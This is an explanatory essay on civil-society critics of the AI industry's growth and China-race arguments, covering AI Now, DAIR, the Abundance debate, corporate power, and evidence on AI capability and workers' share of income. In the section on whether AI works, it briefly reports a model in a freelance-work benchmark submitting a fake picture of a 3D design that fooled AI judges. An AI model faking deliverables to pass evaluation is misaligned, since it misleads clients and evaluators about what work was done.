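# Civil-society critics of the AI industry's case for growth

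## Who the critics are and what the industry's case for growth says

In the mid-2020s, artificial intelligence became a matter of economic policy in the United States. The companies that build the largest AI systems wanted power lines, building permits, chips and relief from state regulation. To win government support, they argued that AI policy should above all speed AI's development, because prosperity depends on it. This argument is the growth framing. It usually accompanies the race narrative, the claim that the US must build AI faster than China and should therefore support its AI companies rather than restrain them.

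A loose set of civil-society organizations and scholars rejects the industry's arguments about growth and China. The best-known organizations are the AI Now Institute, which works on AI policy, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which does research outside the large companies. Academics and journalists who belong to neither share much of their view. Their shared objection is that both arguments mainly protect a concentration of power, meaning a few companies' control over the data, computing, money and political access that AI needs.

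### Big Tech, large-scale AI and AGI

Big Tech means the largest US technology companies, chiefly Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. The label caught on around 2013, according to *Confronting Tech Power*, a 2023 AI Now report by Kak and Myers West, who like it partly because it recalls Big Tobacco and Big Oil. It usually doesn't include OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT and one of the most active advocates of the case for growth. But Kak and Myers West described AI startups in general as "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", because they rent their servers from Big Tech companies.

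Companies make large-scale AI by training very large general-purpose models with vast amounts of data and computing power. Most of the policy fight is about this kind of AI because it is the kind that needs enormous data centers. Its builders have worked on the rule that more data and computing power give better performance, and few companies can afford to follow that rule very far.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a term for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, but nobody has settled what would count as reaching it. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) traces the term to 1997, when it distinguished such AI from "expert systems", programs that followed fixed rules in one narrow field. OpenAI and other companies revived it in the 2010s, first for a research goal and later for marketing. One agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI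 that can generate $100 billion in profits. AI Now cites a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Systems have changed a great deal since AI Now published that figure in June 2025, so it is better evidence of how unsettled the term is than of what the technology cannot do.

### The case for building fast

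The strongest version of the industry's case for growth is that delay harms people. Economic growth raises living standards over the long run, and AI could add to it directly, by making workers more productive, and indirectly, by speeding the research that leads to new drugs, materials and sources of energy. If so, a year of delay means that treatments arrive a year later and incomes are lower than they might have been, and most of the people harmed never learn of it. Delay at home also does not stop the technology, since a rival state could build it first and set the terms for everyone else.

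President Trump made a version of this official policy on January 23, 2025. His order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), commits the US to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It required officials to identify what agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump had already revoked, and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that obstructed the new policy. It also gave them 180 days to write a plan. The order is under two pages long and does not argue for the link between dominance and flourishing.

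In July, The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". It says that breakthroughs in medicine and manufacturing would raise the standard of living for all Americans, that building the infrastructure would create well-paid jobs, and that AI would complement people's work, not replace it. Its argument about China is that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's rules for AI and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan tells agencies to remove regulations that hinder AI, speed up permits for data centers and power plants, and consider withholding AI-related funds from states whose rules might make the money less effective.

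Parts of the plan are more careful than its slogans. It calls for projects in fields such as health care, energy and farming, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. It also tells the government's statistical agencies to study job losses and wages. This suggests that in July 2025 the government did not yet have good data to support its promise. The plan also addresses the complaint that AI belongs to a few companies. The White House observed that startups and academics often cannot get large amounts of computing without long contracts far beyond their budgets. The plan proposes a financial market for computing, like those for commodities, and support for models that anyone can download and modify. In Paris that February, Vice President Vance had gone further and offered the growth side's own explanation of how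 big companies stay big, arguing that heavy regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents".

The industry's case for growth has supporters well outside software. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) includes endorsements from American Beverage, a trade group that looks forward to manufacturing jobs, and from the chief executive of the oil company Chevron, who compared AI with earlier American triumphs in steel and energy.

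Ten days before the order, OpenAI had made the companies' case in *AI in America* (2025), with a foreword by Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs. The paper relies on a story about cars. In its account, Britain had some of the earliest ones, but the Red Flag Act of 1865 required a person with a flag to walk ahead of each vehicle and limited it to four miles an hour. America built roads instead and got the industry. The history supports this story much less well than Lehane suggests. Parliament wrote the act for heavy steam engines, twenty years before Karl Benz's first petrol car, and exempted light vehicles in 1896, when the car industry was barely under way anywhere. Still, early rules can fit a technology badly and outlast their reason, and that general point does not depend on the example.

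The rest of the document is more concrete. OpenAI said that building data centers, power supply and chip plants would create tens of thousands of skilled-trade jobs and help to reindustrialize the country. It estimated that $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI projects, and warned that whatever the US failed to attract would flow to projects with Chinese backing. Some of the money might go to neither. The company also proposed that developers who volunteered for federal testing get federal protection from state rules on the same risks.

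By 2026, OpenAI's emphasis had shifted from making wealth to sharing it. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed ideas to "share prosperity" and offered research grants of up to $100,000 to people who would develop them. AI Now uses the term "AI industrial policy" in a more critical sense, to mean government support for the AI industry itself through subsidies, purchasing, permits, energy supply or export controls.

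In the week of the November midterm elections, Lehane (2026) published *Special Edition*, a personal essay in OpenAI's newsletter, in which he asked 2028 presidential candidates to offer a new social contract modeled on Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. He wanted a "third path" between letting AI advance without speed limits and leaving it to a self-appointed elite. In Lehane's own polling, 66 percent of voters support continued AI development and 24 percent favor a pause. But the 66 percent includes 53 percent who also want stronger safeguards, leaving 13 percent who support development without them.

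The industry still described AI as a race after its tone changed. Lehane imagined Democratic candidates raising their hands for a temporary ban on new data centers, and the US losing its lead to China six months later because it lacked computing power. Lehane wrote that this vote could be the new version of the 2002 vote for war in Iraq, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*. Others defend speed without appealing to election politics. In September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, the Center for Data Innovation argued in *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) that safety does not require slowing down.

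### Abundance

Some people outside the AI companies also make a version of the argument for building, though mostly not about AI. Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, and Derek Thompson, a journalist then at the Atlantic, published *Abundance* in 2025. Its thesis is that the way to a better future is to "build and invent more of what we need," as quoted in the magazine Commonweal.

Klein and Thompson address American liberals, and they start by arguing that housing, energy and health care are scarce because of choices people made. In their account, rules that legislators wrote in the 1970s to stop government and industry from doing harm now block dense housing and clean energy, which would help with today's problems. According to WorldCat's description of *Abundance*, laws meant to make government consider the consequences of its actions have made it hard for government to act consequentially.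 They also argue that liberals focused on helping people pay for scarce goods and did too little to make those goods less scarce. Thompson told Publishers Weekly, in *A Path Forward for Liberals*, that reporting for the book had extended the idea to science and technology more broadly.

AI has a modest place in the book. In the opening sketch of the year 2050, people work shorter weeks and fewer are poor because of AI, labor rights and economic reforms together, rather than growth alone. The argument against slow permitting is still relevant to AI policy, because data centers need permits, land and power, and anyone who wants to build one quickly can use that argument.

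AI Now makes this complaint. In its 2025 report, the institute described abundance as a convenient tool for companies that want public subsidies and more energy, and pointed out that data centers use the renewable power that Klein and Thompson want for the climate. It said data centers use 4.59 percent of all energy in the US, double their share in 2018, though that number fits estimates for electricity, not total energy. The complaint is a fair warning about who will borrow the abundance argument, but it does little to refute that argument, because permitting may be too slow for apartment buildings and wind farms regardless of what OpenAI wants to build.

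The deeper disagreement is about what politics is for. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, suggests in *The Abundance Debate We're Not Having* that Klein and Thompson's book can be read as one long question about whether we can solve our problems with supply. Klein and Thompson would rather expand the provision of goods than fight over who gets what. AI Now and its allies think this fight is already under way over AI and that the companies are winning it.

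### AI Now, DAIR and their allies

Meredith Whittaker and the scholar Kate Crawford founded AI Now in 2017. Its early campaigns were about particular uses of AI, such as facial recognition, which several US cities banned after local protest. The institute still sees those bans as proof that a technology can be stopped even when it looks unstoppable.

In November 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer-protection law, brought in several people from AI Now to advise the office of its chair, Lina Khan. OpenAI released ChatGPT during their last month there. Kak and Myers West wrote *Confronting Tech Power* soon afterwards. They concluded from the experience that AI companies are already subject to existing law, so regulators need not start from nothing. The 2025 Action Plan, by contrast, orders a review of FTC investigations begun under the previous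 administration, to make sure that they do not "unduly burden AI innovation".

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West are co-executive directors of AI Now. Kak advises governments on AI regulation, and Myers West has been an adviser to the FTC. Meredith Whittaker worked at Google, where she helped organize the 2018 staff walkout, and became president of the messaging service Signal in 2022.

DAIR grew out of a dispute at Google. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and co-founder of the group Black in AI, was co-lead of the company's ethical AI team. In 2020 Gebru wrote the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. The paper warned about the financial and environmental costs of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and about their tendency to reproduce racism in the internet text they learn from. Google's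 managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names.

Gebru says that Google fired her over the paper, and Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) introduces her that way. Google says she resigned. Jeff Dean, then the head of its AI division, told staff in December 2020 that the paper had ignored too much relevant research. He said Gebru had set conditions for staying, including being told the name of everyone managers had consulted in reviewing the paper, and would work out a date to leave if Google refused. Google refused and accepted what it took to be a resignation. Gebru agrees that she set conditions, but says she had offered to discuss a leaving date after a holiday and Google cut her off at once. Google's managers also cited a critical email she had sent to colleagues. The two sides agree on most of the sequence, and Google chose the day she left, but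 they differ over whether offering to negotiate a departure is a resignation.

A year later Gebru founded DAIR with support from the MacArthur Foundation, which describes the institute as "community-rooted" and as a counter to Big Tech's influence over AI research. The apparent reasoning is that if a company can stop its own researchers from publishing an unwelcome paper, other organizations need to employ researchers too. Bender stayed in Seattle and later wrote *The AI Con* (2025) with Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research. The journalist Karen Hao reported on the disputed paper in 2020 and later wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI.

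These critics often appear together, but no one speaks for all of them. In October 2026 Hao and Khan were among the speakers at a "People's AI Assembly" alongside Mayor Zohran Mamdani and the writer Naomi Klein, according to the AI Now Institute's *Press Archives*. The same page carries a reply to Lehane's essay from AI Now's Kate Brennan, who called the essay "ahistorical at best and harmful at worst". The wider debate includes many other groups. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing ideologies rather than two camps, and Gebru is pictured beside the head of Anthropic and a White House adviser. Gebru has little patience with a separate faction whose main fear is that AI could kill or disempower humanity.

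### Whether the critics oppose growth

Lehane concedes in his essay that data centers became a stand-in for worries about affordability, corporate power and communities losing control. The critics describe their own concerns in similar terms, and these concerns don't amount to wanting a smaller economy.

Their texts mostly support this. Kak and Myers West object to seeing AI as "synonymous with progress", not to progress itself. They want companies to have to show that their products do no harm, as makers of food and medicine must, instead of leaving the public to prove harm. Both of those industries have grown large under such rules. In its 2025 report, AI Now objects that taxpayers and electricity customers carry the risk of an investment boom whose value to the public is unproven. Kak told Democracy Now!, in *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), that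 fines after the fact are not enough and that rules must address the root of the business model. In an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Gebru makes a seemingly more modest demand, that companies be held liable under existing laws.

Some critics want less of the AI industry, not just a fairer share of what it earns. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (2026) opposed a bill in Congress that would speed up data-center construction, and sided with the voters and new representatives who favor moratoria, which would stop that kind of growth at least for a while. AI Now's stated objections, though, are about who pays and who decides. It says the bill would be a "backdoor bailout" of the industry, would override local, state and Tribal authorities, and would give electricity customers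 only token protection in return. Bender and Hanna go further on different grounds, doubting that much of what the industry sells works as advertised. If they are right, there is less growth to share than the industry or its other critics suppose.

Degrowth, which opposes economic growth as such, is a distinct position, and its best-known advocates are not AI critics. The economist Jason Hickel, whom Prospect contrasts with Klein and Thompson, argues that an economy could produce less and leave people better off, with universal health care and less waste. Among writers on AI, Dan McQuillan of Goldsmiths, University of London, comes closest to this position. McQuillan calls for "decomputing", a deliberate retreat from large-scale computing, and connects it with degrowth. Kak, Myers West and Gebru do not base their case on degrowth.

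## The argument that growth and race talk protects corporate power

The critics' argument about corporate power runs in steps:

1. Large-scale AI needs enormous amounts of data and computing power, and a few companies own most of both.
2. Policies that speed up large-scale AI therefore help those companies more than anyone else.
3. The companies and their allies win such policies by saying that prosperity and the contest with China depend on them.
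4. They use the same claims to fight laws that would limit their size or their use of personal data.
5. They come out with more money and better access to politicians, which helps them win the next fight.

This argument is about who gains, so it could be sound even if the industry were right about growth and China. A policy can enrich companies and still be worth adopting, so to make a case against the industry's policies, the critics also have to show that the public gets too little in return.

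### What a few companies own

AI Now set out most of these steps in *Confronting Tech Power* in April 2023. In it, Kak and Myers West attributed Big Tech's dominance of AI to advantages in data, computing and geopolitics.

The data advantage comes from tracking what people do. A company with records of what hundreds of millions of people search for, buy and click on can build better consumer products than a newcomer can, and those products bring in more users and more data. Big Tech companies have also bought other businesses partly for their customer data.

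The computing advantage is mostly a matter of cost. Kak and Myers West cited rough estimates of $20 million in computing to train PaLM, a Google language model, and $3 million a month to run ChatGPT. *Position* (2026), a paper on the risks of training AI on other AI's output, gives a much higher reported cost for training GPT-4, over $100 million. Only a handful of companies own computing infrastructure on this scale, and everyone else rents it from them.

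This is why Kak and Myers West compared AI startups to barnacles. In their account, startups also usually compete with one another to be bought by Big Tech, and the company that owns the servers may control other things they need. In March 2023, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had threatened to cut off customers' access to Bing search data if they used it to build rival AI search tools.

The metaphor of a barnacle on a ship fits some startups better than OpenAI, which has some power over Microsoft. OpenAI got cheap computing from Microsoft in return for billions of dollars in spending commitments and a share of its revenue. But *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) described the two companies as having become dependent on each other. Microsoft could in effect block OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, and OpenAI's board could trigger a clause that denied Microsoft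 its most advanced technology.

Geopolitics helps the companies because officials come to see them as national assets that should be supported and never restrained. Kak and Myers West object that this view equates Big Tech's dominance with American economic strength. The evidence that companies benefit in this way is mainly a record of what they told lawmakers.

### How companies used China against regulation

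In April 2018, a press photographer took a picture of the notes that Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, brought to a congressional hearing. If asked about breaking up Facebook, he planned to call US tech companies a "key asset for America" and to say that a breakup "strengthens Chinese companies". The AI Now Institute opens its evidence on antitrust, the law against monopolies, with these notes and a similar remark by Facebook's Sheryl Sandberg in 2019.

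The lobbying became more organized in 2021, when the House of Representatives was considering several antitrust bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, argued in a paper that the bills would endanger national security. One bill would have made large platforms share data with other services, and the association warned that foreign organizations might get hold of it. Other bills would have restricted mergers, and the association complained that foreign rivals would face no such limits. Twelve former security officials later signed a similarly worded letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or otherwise linked to Big Tech.

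This is good evidence that the companies brought up China when their own size was at stake. It is less direct evidence about AI, because the immediate dispute was over social networks, app stores and online shops. The signatories' ties are a reason to check their claims but don't disprove them, and it is fair to ask whether a merger law that binds only American companies would put those companies at a disadvantage.

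On the substance, AI Now cites President Biden's 2021 order on competition, in which he rejected the idea that the US should tolerate monopolies at home in order to match foreign ones. It also points out that China was then fining its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent. But some scholars think Beijing was using antitrust law to bring private companies back under state control. If so, the fines are weak evidence about whether breaking up large companies makes a country more competitive.

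A similar argument came up over privacy, when an official of the US Chamber of Commerce warned that a federal privacy bill could hold American companies back in a "global race with China to lead the world in AI". AI Now also cites Zuckerberg's warning that consent rules for facial recognition could leave the US behind. His full answer to the Senate was milder, since he supported special consent for the technology as long as American companies could still innovate. The institute points out that China has passed a growing body of data-protection law while the US still lacks a general federal privacy law. It concedes that China's surveillance record is bad and that its privacy laws may be weak in practice.

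The third use of the race narrative was to win public money. Congress set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence under Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. After it closed in 2021, Schmidt continued its work through a privately funded group. The commission had called the concentration of the AI industry a threat to American competitiveness, because startups could not afford enough computing. Officials cited that warning when they designed the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of data and computing for researchers. AI Now objected that the government planned to build the resource through partnerships with private companies and would in practice have to rent from Big Tech's cloud providers, paying the same companies the plan was meant to reduce dependence on.

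That example supports the critics' argument more strongly than the photographed notes or the letter, because it holds even if everyone involved was sincere. Once a few companies own the machines, even a program meant to weaken those companies can end up as one of their customers.

### Promises of AGI and public money

*Artificial Power*, which AI Now published in June 2025, extends the argument to AGI. Brennan and colleagues call AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a promise so large and vague makes any present drawback look small. They again cite Schmidt, who argued that people are not organized to solve climate change, so it is better to build the data centers and let AI solve it. Earlier promises that technology would fix a social problem at least had to explain how. The authors also think that talk of AGI shifts authority from nurses and teachers to technologists who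 know much less about hospitals and schools.

They compare today's spending with the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about a billion dollars on AI, partly out of fear of Japan. They say the program failed even by its own standards. One failure forty years ago is too little evidence to judge whether the present boom will pay off, but the program does show that Washington was funding AI out of fear of a foreign rival long before that rival was China.

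Brennan and colleagues then argue that the companies are becoming too big to fail. In 2025, seven technology companies made up more than 30 percent of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. A collapse in AI spending would hurt many people who have never bought an AI product, which gives governments a reason to keep that spending going.

The public bears some of the risk. Utilities invest billions of dollars in new power supply for data centers whose minimum contracts last about two years on average, and if demand disappears, other customers may have to pay. Indiana exempts data centers from its 7 percent sales tax on electricity for up to fifty years. A large data center might spend $492.6 million a year on power, so the state would forgo about $34 million a year, or more than $1.7 billion over fifty years. That estimate assumes that the data center would have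 come to Indiana without the tax break and will still be running in fifty years. The authors also blame data centers for a 37 percent rise in Georgia's electricity bills in less than two years, but Georgians were also paying for a nuclear plant that had run far over budget.

Companies first used the race narrative mainly to resist regulation. By 2025, officials were also using it to justify investment, subsidies and export controls, a shift that began under Biden. OpenAI argued that national security required letting AI companies train on copyrighted work.

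Export controls complicate the critics' story, however. The government used the race narrative to justify closing a huge market to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and the company was deeply unhappy about it. This suggests that the narrative is not simply a tool of the industry, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge as much by calling it a double-edged sword. Lobbying figures from the nonprofit Issue One, cited in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI action plan raises concerns over people rights amid regulatory rollback* (2025), fit that description. Eight of the largest technology companies had spent a combined $36 million on lobbying so far that year. OpenAI's spending was up 44 percent on the year before, and Nvidia's was up 388 percent.

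*Artificial Power* also contains AI Now's fullest reply to the abundance argument. Brennan and colleagues complain that data centers use up clean power, and they also argue that politicians cite AI's needs as a reason to burn more fossil fuel. In April 2025 Trump signed an order that cited data centers as a justification for expanding coal mining. They also cite a Goldman Sachs forecast that data centers' demand for power will grow 160 percent by 2030. In the next chapter, though, they warn that such forecasts tend to be too high, partly because developers ask several utilities for the same power and each utility counts the request. If they are right, the forecast is weak support for their reply.

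### The scholars' route

The computer scientists and linguists among the critics reached a similar conclusion by studying the technology. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether ever larger language models were necessary and what they cost.

Some of the harms the paper described were environmental. It cited estimates that training one fairly small model took as much energy as a flight across the US, and that an automated search for a better model design emitted as much carbon dioxide as an average person does in almost sixty years. The second estimate was about 88 times too high, as Google engineers calculated later in 2021. The paper's point about fairness, that poor communities tend to suffer most from climate change and are least likely to benefit from the models, does not depend on the exact number.

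"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also raised concerns about data. Text from the internet overrepresents people who are online a lot and have not been harassed into leaving, so a bigger dataset is not automatically more representative. Very large datasets also create what the paper calls "documentation debt", because nobody recorded what went into them and they soon become too big to check. The paper describes a model trained on such data as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning, hence the parrots in the title. Whether this describes current systems is disputed, but the points about cost and data do not depend on it.

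Bender and colleagues recommended weighing the costs first, choosing and documenting data carefully, and looking for research directions other than making models bigger. The link to corporate power is that large models are expensive, so if progress means bigger models, the companies that can pay for them decide what counts as progress.

Part of the cost of building AI models does not appear in the companies' accounts. *Position* cites an estimate that paying people for the text in training datasets, even at conservative wages, would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. Other workers label data or screen violent material for very little money. Time reported in 2023 that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. These workers are a main subject of DAIR's research. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project led by the sociologist Milagros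 Miceli, data workers in several countries investigate their own workplaces and publish what they find. In a 2022 essay for the magazine Noema, Adrienne Williams, Miceli and Gebru argued that well-paid engineers should organize with data workers.

In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna extend the argument to the products. They think "AI" is a marketing label for a set of unrelated technologies, and they suggest that anyone who hears a grand claim should ask what the system automates, who tested it and who benefits. This is in some tension with AI Now's warnings about power, since it is not obvious why anyone should fear a monopoly in products that don't work. Bender and Hanna answer that a manager can use the promise of AI to cut staff or worsen working conditions whether or not the software can do the job.

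Hao's *Empire of AI* compares the big AI companies to colonial empires because they take data and creative work that others made, rely on cheap labor abroad, and hire so many of the field's researchers that they shape what the public knows about AI. They also use the race narrative to justify their expansion, much as empires warned that a more dangerous empire would otherwise win. The book is strongest on the people Hao interviewed, including data workers in Kenya and Chileans who opposed a Google data center. It is less reliable on water. In 2025 the writer Andy Masley showed that Hao had confused units and overstated the Chilean data center's water use relative to the local population's by a factor of a thousand or more, an error Hao acknowledged.

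Gebru's alternative is small systems, each built for a particular task by people who know it well. She says small companies were building translation tools for African languages when Meta announced one model for two hundred languages, and investors told them to give up. Small systems are also easier to test, because their makers can say what they are supposed to do. Brennan and colleagues also prefer small systems but warn that size alone changes little. Microsoft, Apple, Meta and Google sell or release small models and still lobby for the infrastructure that large ones need.

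### The critics' program

AI Now wants to put the burden of proof on companies, using finance as a model alongside food and medicine. Nobody can predict exactly which bank will cause a crisis, so after several crises governments began to expect banks to show that they were controlling their risks. Kak was still arguing for this in September 2026, when industry leaders were calling for a slowdown. According to the AI Now Institute's *Related Press*, Kak asked for a structure that "doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job".

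AI Now wants bright-line rules that ban some uses of AI no matter what proof a company offers. These uses are reading workers' emotions, denying health insurance claims, replacing public school teachers, and setting prices or wages from surveillance data. Such bans can block useful applications along with harmful ones, but a small agency can enforce them without first having to win a statistical argument with a company's engineers.

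Other proposals call for structural separation, which means stopping a company that runs essential infrastructure from also owning businesses that depend on it. Brennan and colleagues would ban the largest cloud companies from investing in, or forming partnerships with, AI startups that compete with them. They also welcomed the Justice Department's request that Google sell its Chrome browser, which a judge refused in September 2025. The ban on partnerships could backfire, because OpenAI and Anthropic got much of their computing power through such deals. Without those deals, Big Tech's own laboratories might have faced fewer rivals.

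Limits on data collection would reduce the data advantage at its source. Italy's privacy regulator used data-protection law to block ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, and in a few cases the FTC has made companies delete models trained on data they should not have had. Privacy rules can also increase a dominant company's advantage. Kak and Myers West argue that Google's Privacy Sandbox restricted what other companies could learn about people while Google went on collecting information directly, so they want regulators to handle privacy and competition together.

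AI Now puts at least as much hope in workers as in regulators. Hollywood writers and actors won some contractual protection from AI after striking in 2023. Nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large health-care company, stopped their employer from introducing software that had underestimated how sick patients were. These workers could see what the software did, and they could refuse to work. *Artificial Power* admits that the tech industry itself has hardly any union members.

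The AI Now Institute is much less keen on audits, which check a system for harms such as bias. It credits independent researchers and journalists with exposing serious problems this way, but objects to audits as the main form of regulation. There is no agreement on what an auditor should look for. Europe's Digital Services Act requires companies to examine "systemic risks", but there are no official methods for doing so, and the consulting firm Deloitte has offered to apply its own. Audits are also expensive, and the work often falls to researchers and communities with little money. Even a perfect audit might show only that an unjust system works as intended.

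AI Now's best evidence is a facial-recognition law in Washington state that Microsoft supported. Many advocates wanted to ban police use of the technology, but the law required audits and consultation instead. The institute does not object to inspections that test for a specific legal violation, such as the Australian competition regulator's examination of the travel site Trivago's algorithm.

Other scholars want to improve audits rather than rely on them less. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) propose evaluating auditors and perhaps accrediting them. The German Marshall Fund, in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, welcomes the spread of audits but wants clear standards. According to Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by ‘audit-washing’ practices*, the think tank also warns that bad audits can divert attention from harm or even excuse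 it. By 2025 AI Now was itself asking for independent testing of AI companies' models, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether bans should come first.

On July 22, 2025, the day before the White House released its own plan, the AI Now Institute and more than ninety other organizations launched a People's AI Action Plan. The signers included DAIR, teachers' and service workers' unions, environmental groups and the Writers Guild of America East. Some of these groups had just helped defeat a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. In their statement, the organizations call for "public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future, and security for all", and say that Big Tech and Big Oil lobbyists must not write the rules. According to AI Now, the concrete policies would come from the member organizations, each working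 on its own issues.

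## Where critics and growth advocates part, and what the evidence shows

AI companies and their critics disagree about whether AI works as its sellers claim, who gains when it adds to growth, how real the race with China is, and who pays if the boom goes wrong. The evidence on all four has changed since AI Now published its main reports, and some of the newer evidence counts against the critics.

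### Whether AI works as claimed

Kak and Myers West wrote in 2023 that AI systems often fail to do what their makers promise. Two years later, the AI Now Institute raised the same doubt about AGI. It cited a survey in which most researchers doubted that scaling would be enough, and 84 percent called the neural networks behind large models "insufficient" for AGI. The institute also criticized the tests that companies advertise, such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It argued that these tests measure a narrow ability to answer clear, closed-ended questions and are little help in predicting whether AI will cure cancer. It also cited scholars who hold that large models can only compress and remix what people have already made.

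In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude, the company's AI, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the proof, and several independently written programs accepted it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported further checks, which also found no errors.

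AI Now's criticism of closed-ended tests does not apply to Claude's result on the Riemann hypothesis, because there was no answer key and no existing proof for Claude to rework. But a computer can check whether a proof is correct, and most paid work can't be checked that way.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is closer to ordinary work. It draws on 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers gave AI agents the same brief and files, and human evaluators compared each result with the original and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, evaluators judged the best agent's work acceptable on 2.5 percent of the projects.

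By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 16.1 percent, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Part of the gain came from a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the other models had $50. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times the best result of a year earlier.

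This part of the critique has clearly weakened. In 2025 critics could accurately say that AI agents failed at nearly all freelance projects, but that is no longer true. Fable 5.2 still fails at most of them, and the index excludes physical labor and projects that require dealing with other people. The agents also receive a written brief, so they don't have to find out what the client wants. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The findings of the survey of researchers may also still hold, because it asked about scaling current methods, and having one agent check another's work is a different kind of improvement.

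These results are also no evidence that software can read workers' emotions or judge how sick a patient is. Each product has to be tested where people use it, against outcomes chosen in advance. The testers should probably be human for now. The Center for AI Safety, which helped build the index, tried AI judges and found that they overrated one model's work almost threefold. That model had submitted a fake picture of a 3D design, which a judge could catch only by opening the design itself.

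The argument about corporate power does not depend on AI failing. If anything, control of data centers is worth more when the systems inside them can do 41 percent of the projects rather than 2.5 percent. But better AI weakens the claim that the public gets too little in return for its support. AI Now calls the boom a bubble. That is harder to believe when the product is improving this fast, although a useful technology can still ruin its investors, as many British railways did in the 1840s. The critics would have a stronger case if they conceded that AI increasingly works and asked who will get the money.

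### Who gains from growth

An economy can grow while its workers get poorer. Suppose that output is 100 and workers receive 60 percent of it, so total pay is 60. AI then raises output to 103, but labor's share falls to 55 percent. Total pay drops to 56.65 (0.55 × 103), a fall of 5.6 percent, while owners' income rises from 40 to 46.35, or about 16 percent. Total pay would have stayed at 60 if labor's share had fallen only to 58.25 percent, or if output had risen to about 109.

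The example is harsher than what has happened over the past quarter century. Labor's share of US business output fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*) to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). At the lower share, output has to be 21 percent larger to keep total pay unchanged. American output has grown by much more than that since 2000, so total pay has risen, but more slowly than output.

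The latest figures look more like the example. Labor's share fell from 53.7 to 52.8 percent in one quarter. For total pay not to fall, output would have had to grow by about 1.7 percent in those three months, or 7 percent at an annual rate, far above normal. Statisticians revise quarterly figures, so one quarter is weak evidence. But another measure also shows a low share. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income.

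The growth side can point to productivity, or output per hour of work, which rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports a smaller gain over the full year, about equal to the average since the 1940s. AI may be raising productivity, but the national figures do not yet show an unusual boom. Profit growth has been stronger. Crosby cites official data showing that corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter, after a rise of $74.4 billion in the first. Those figures cover all corporations, most of which do not sell AI.

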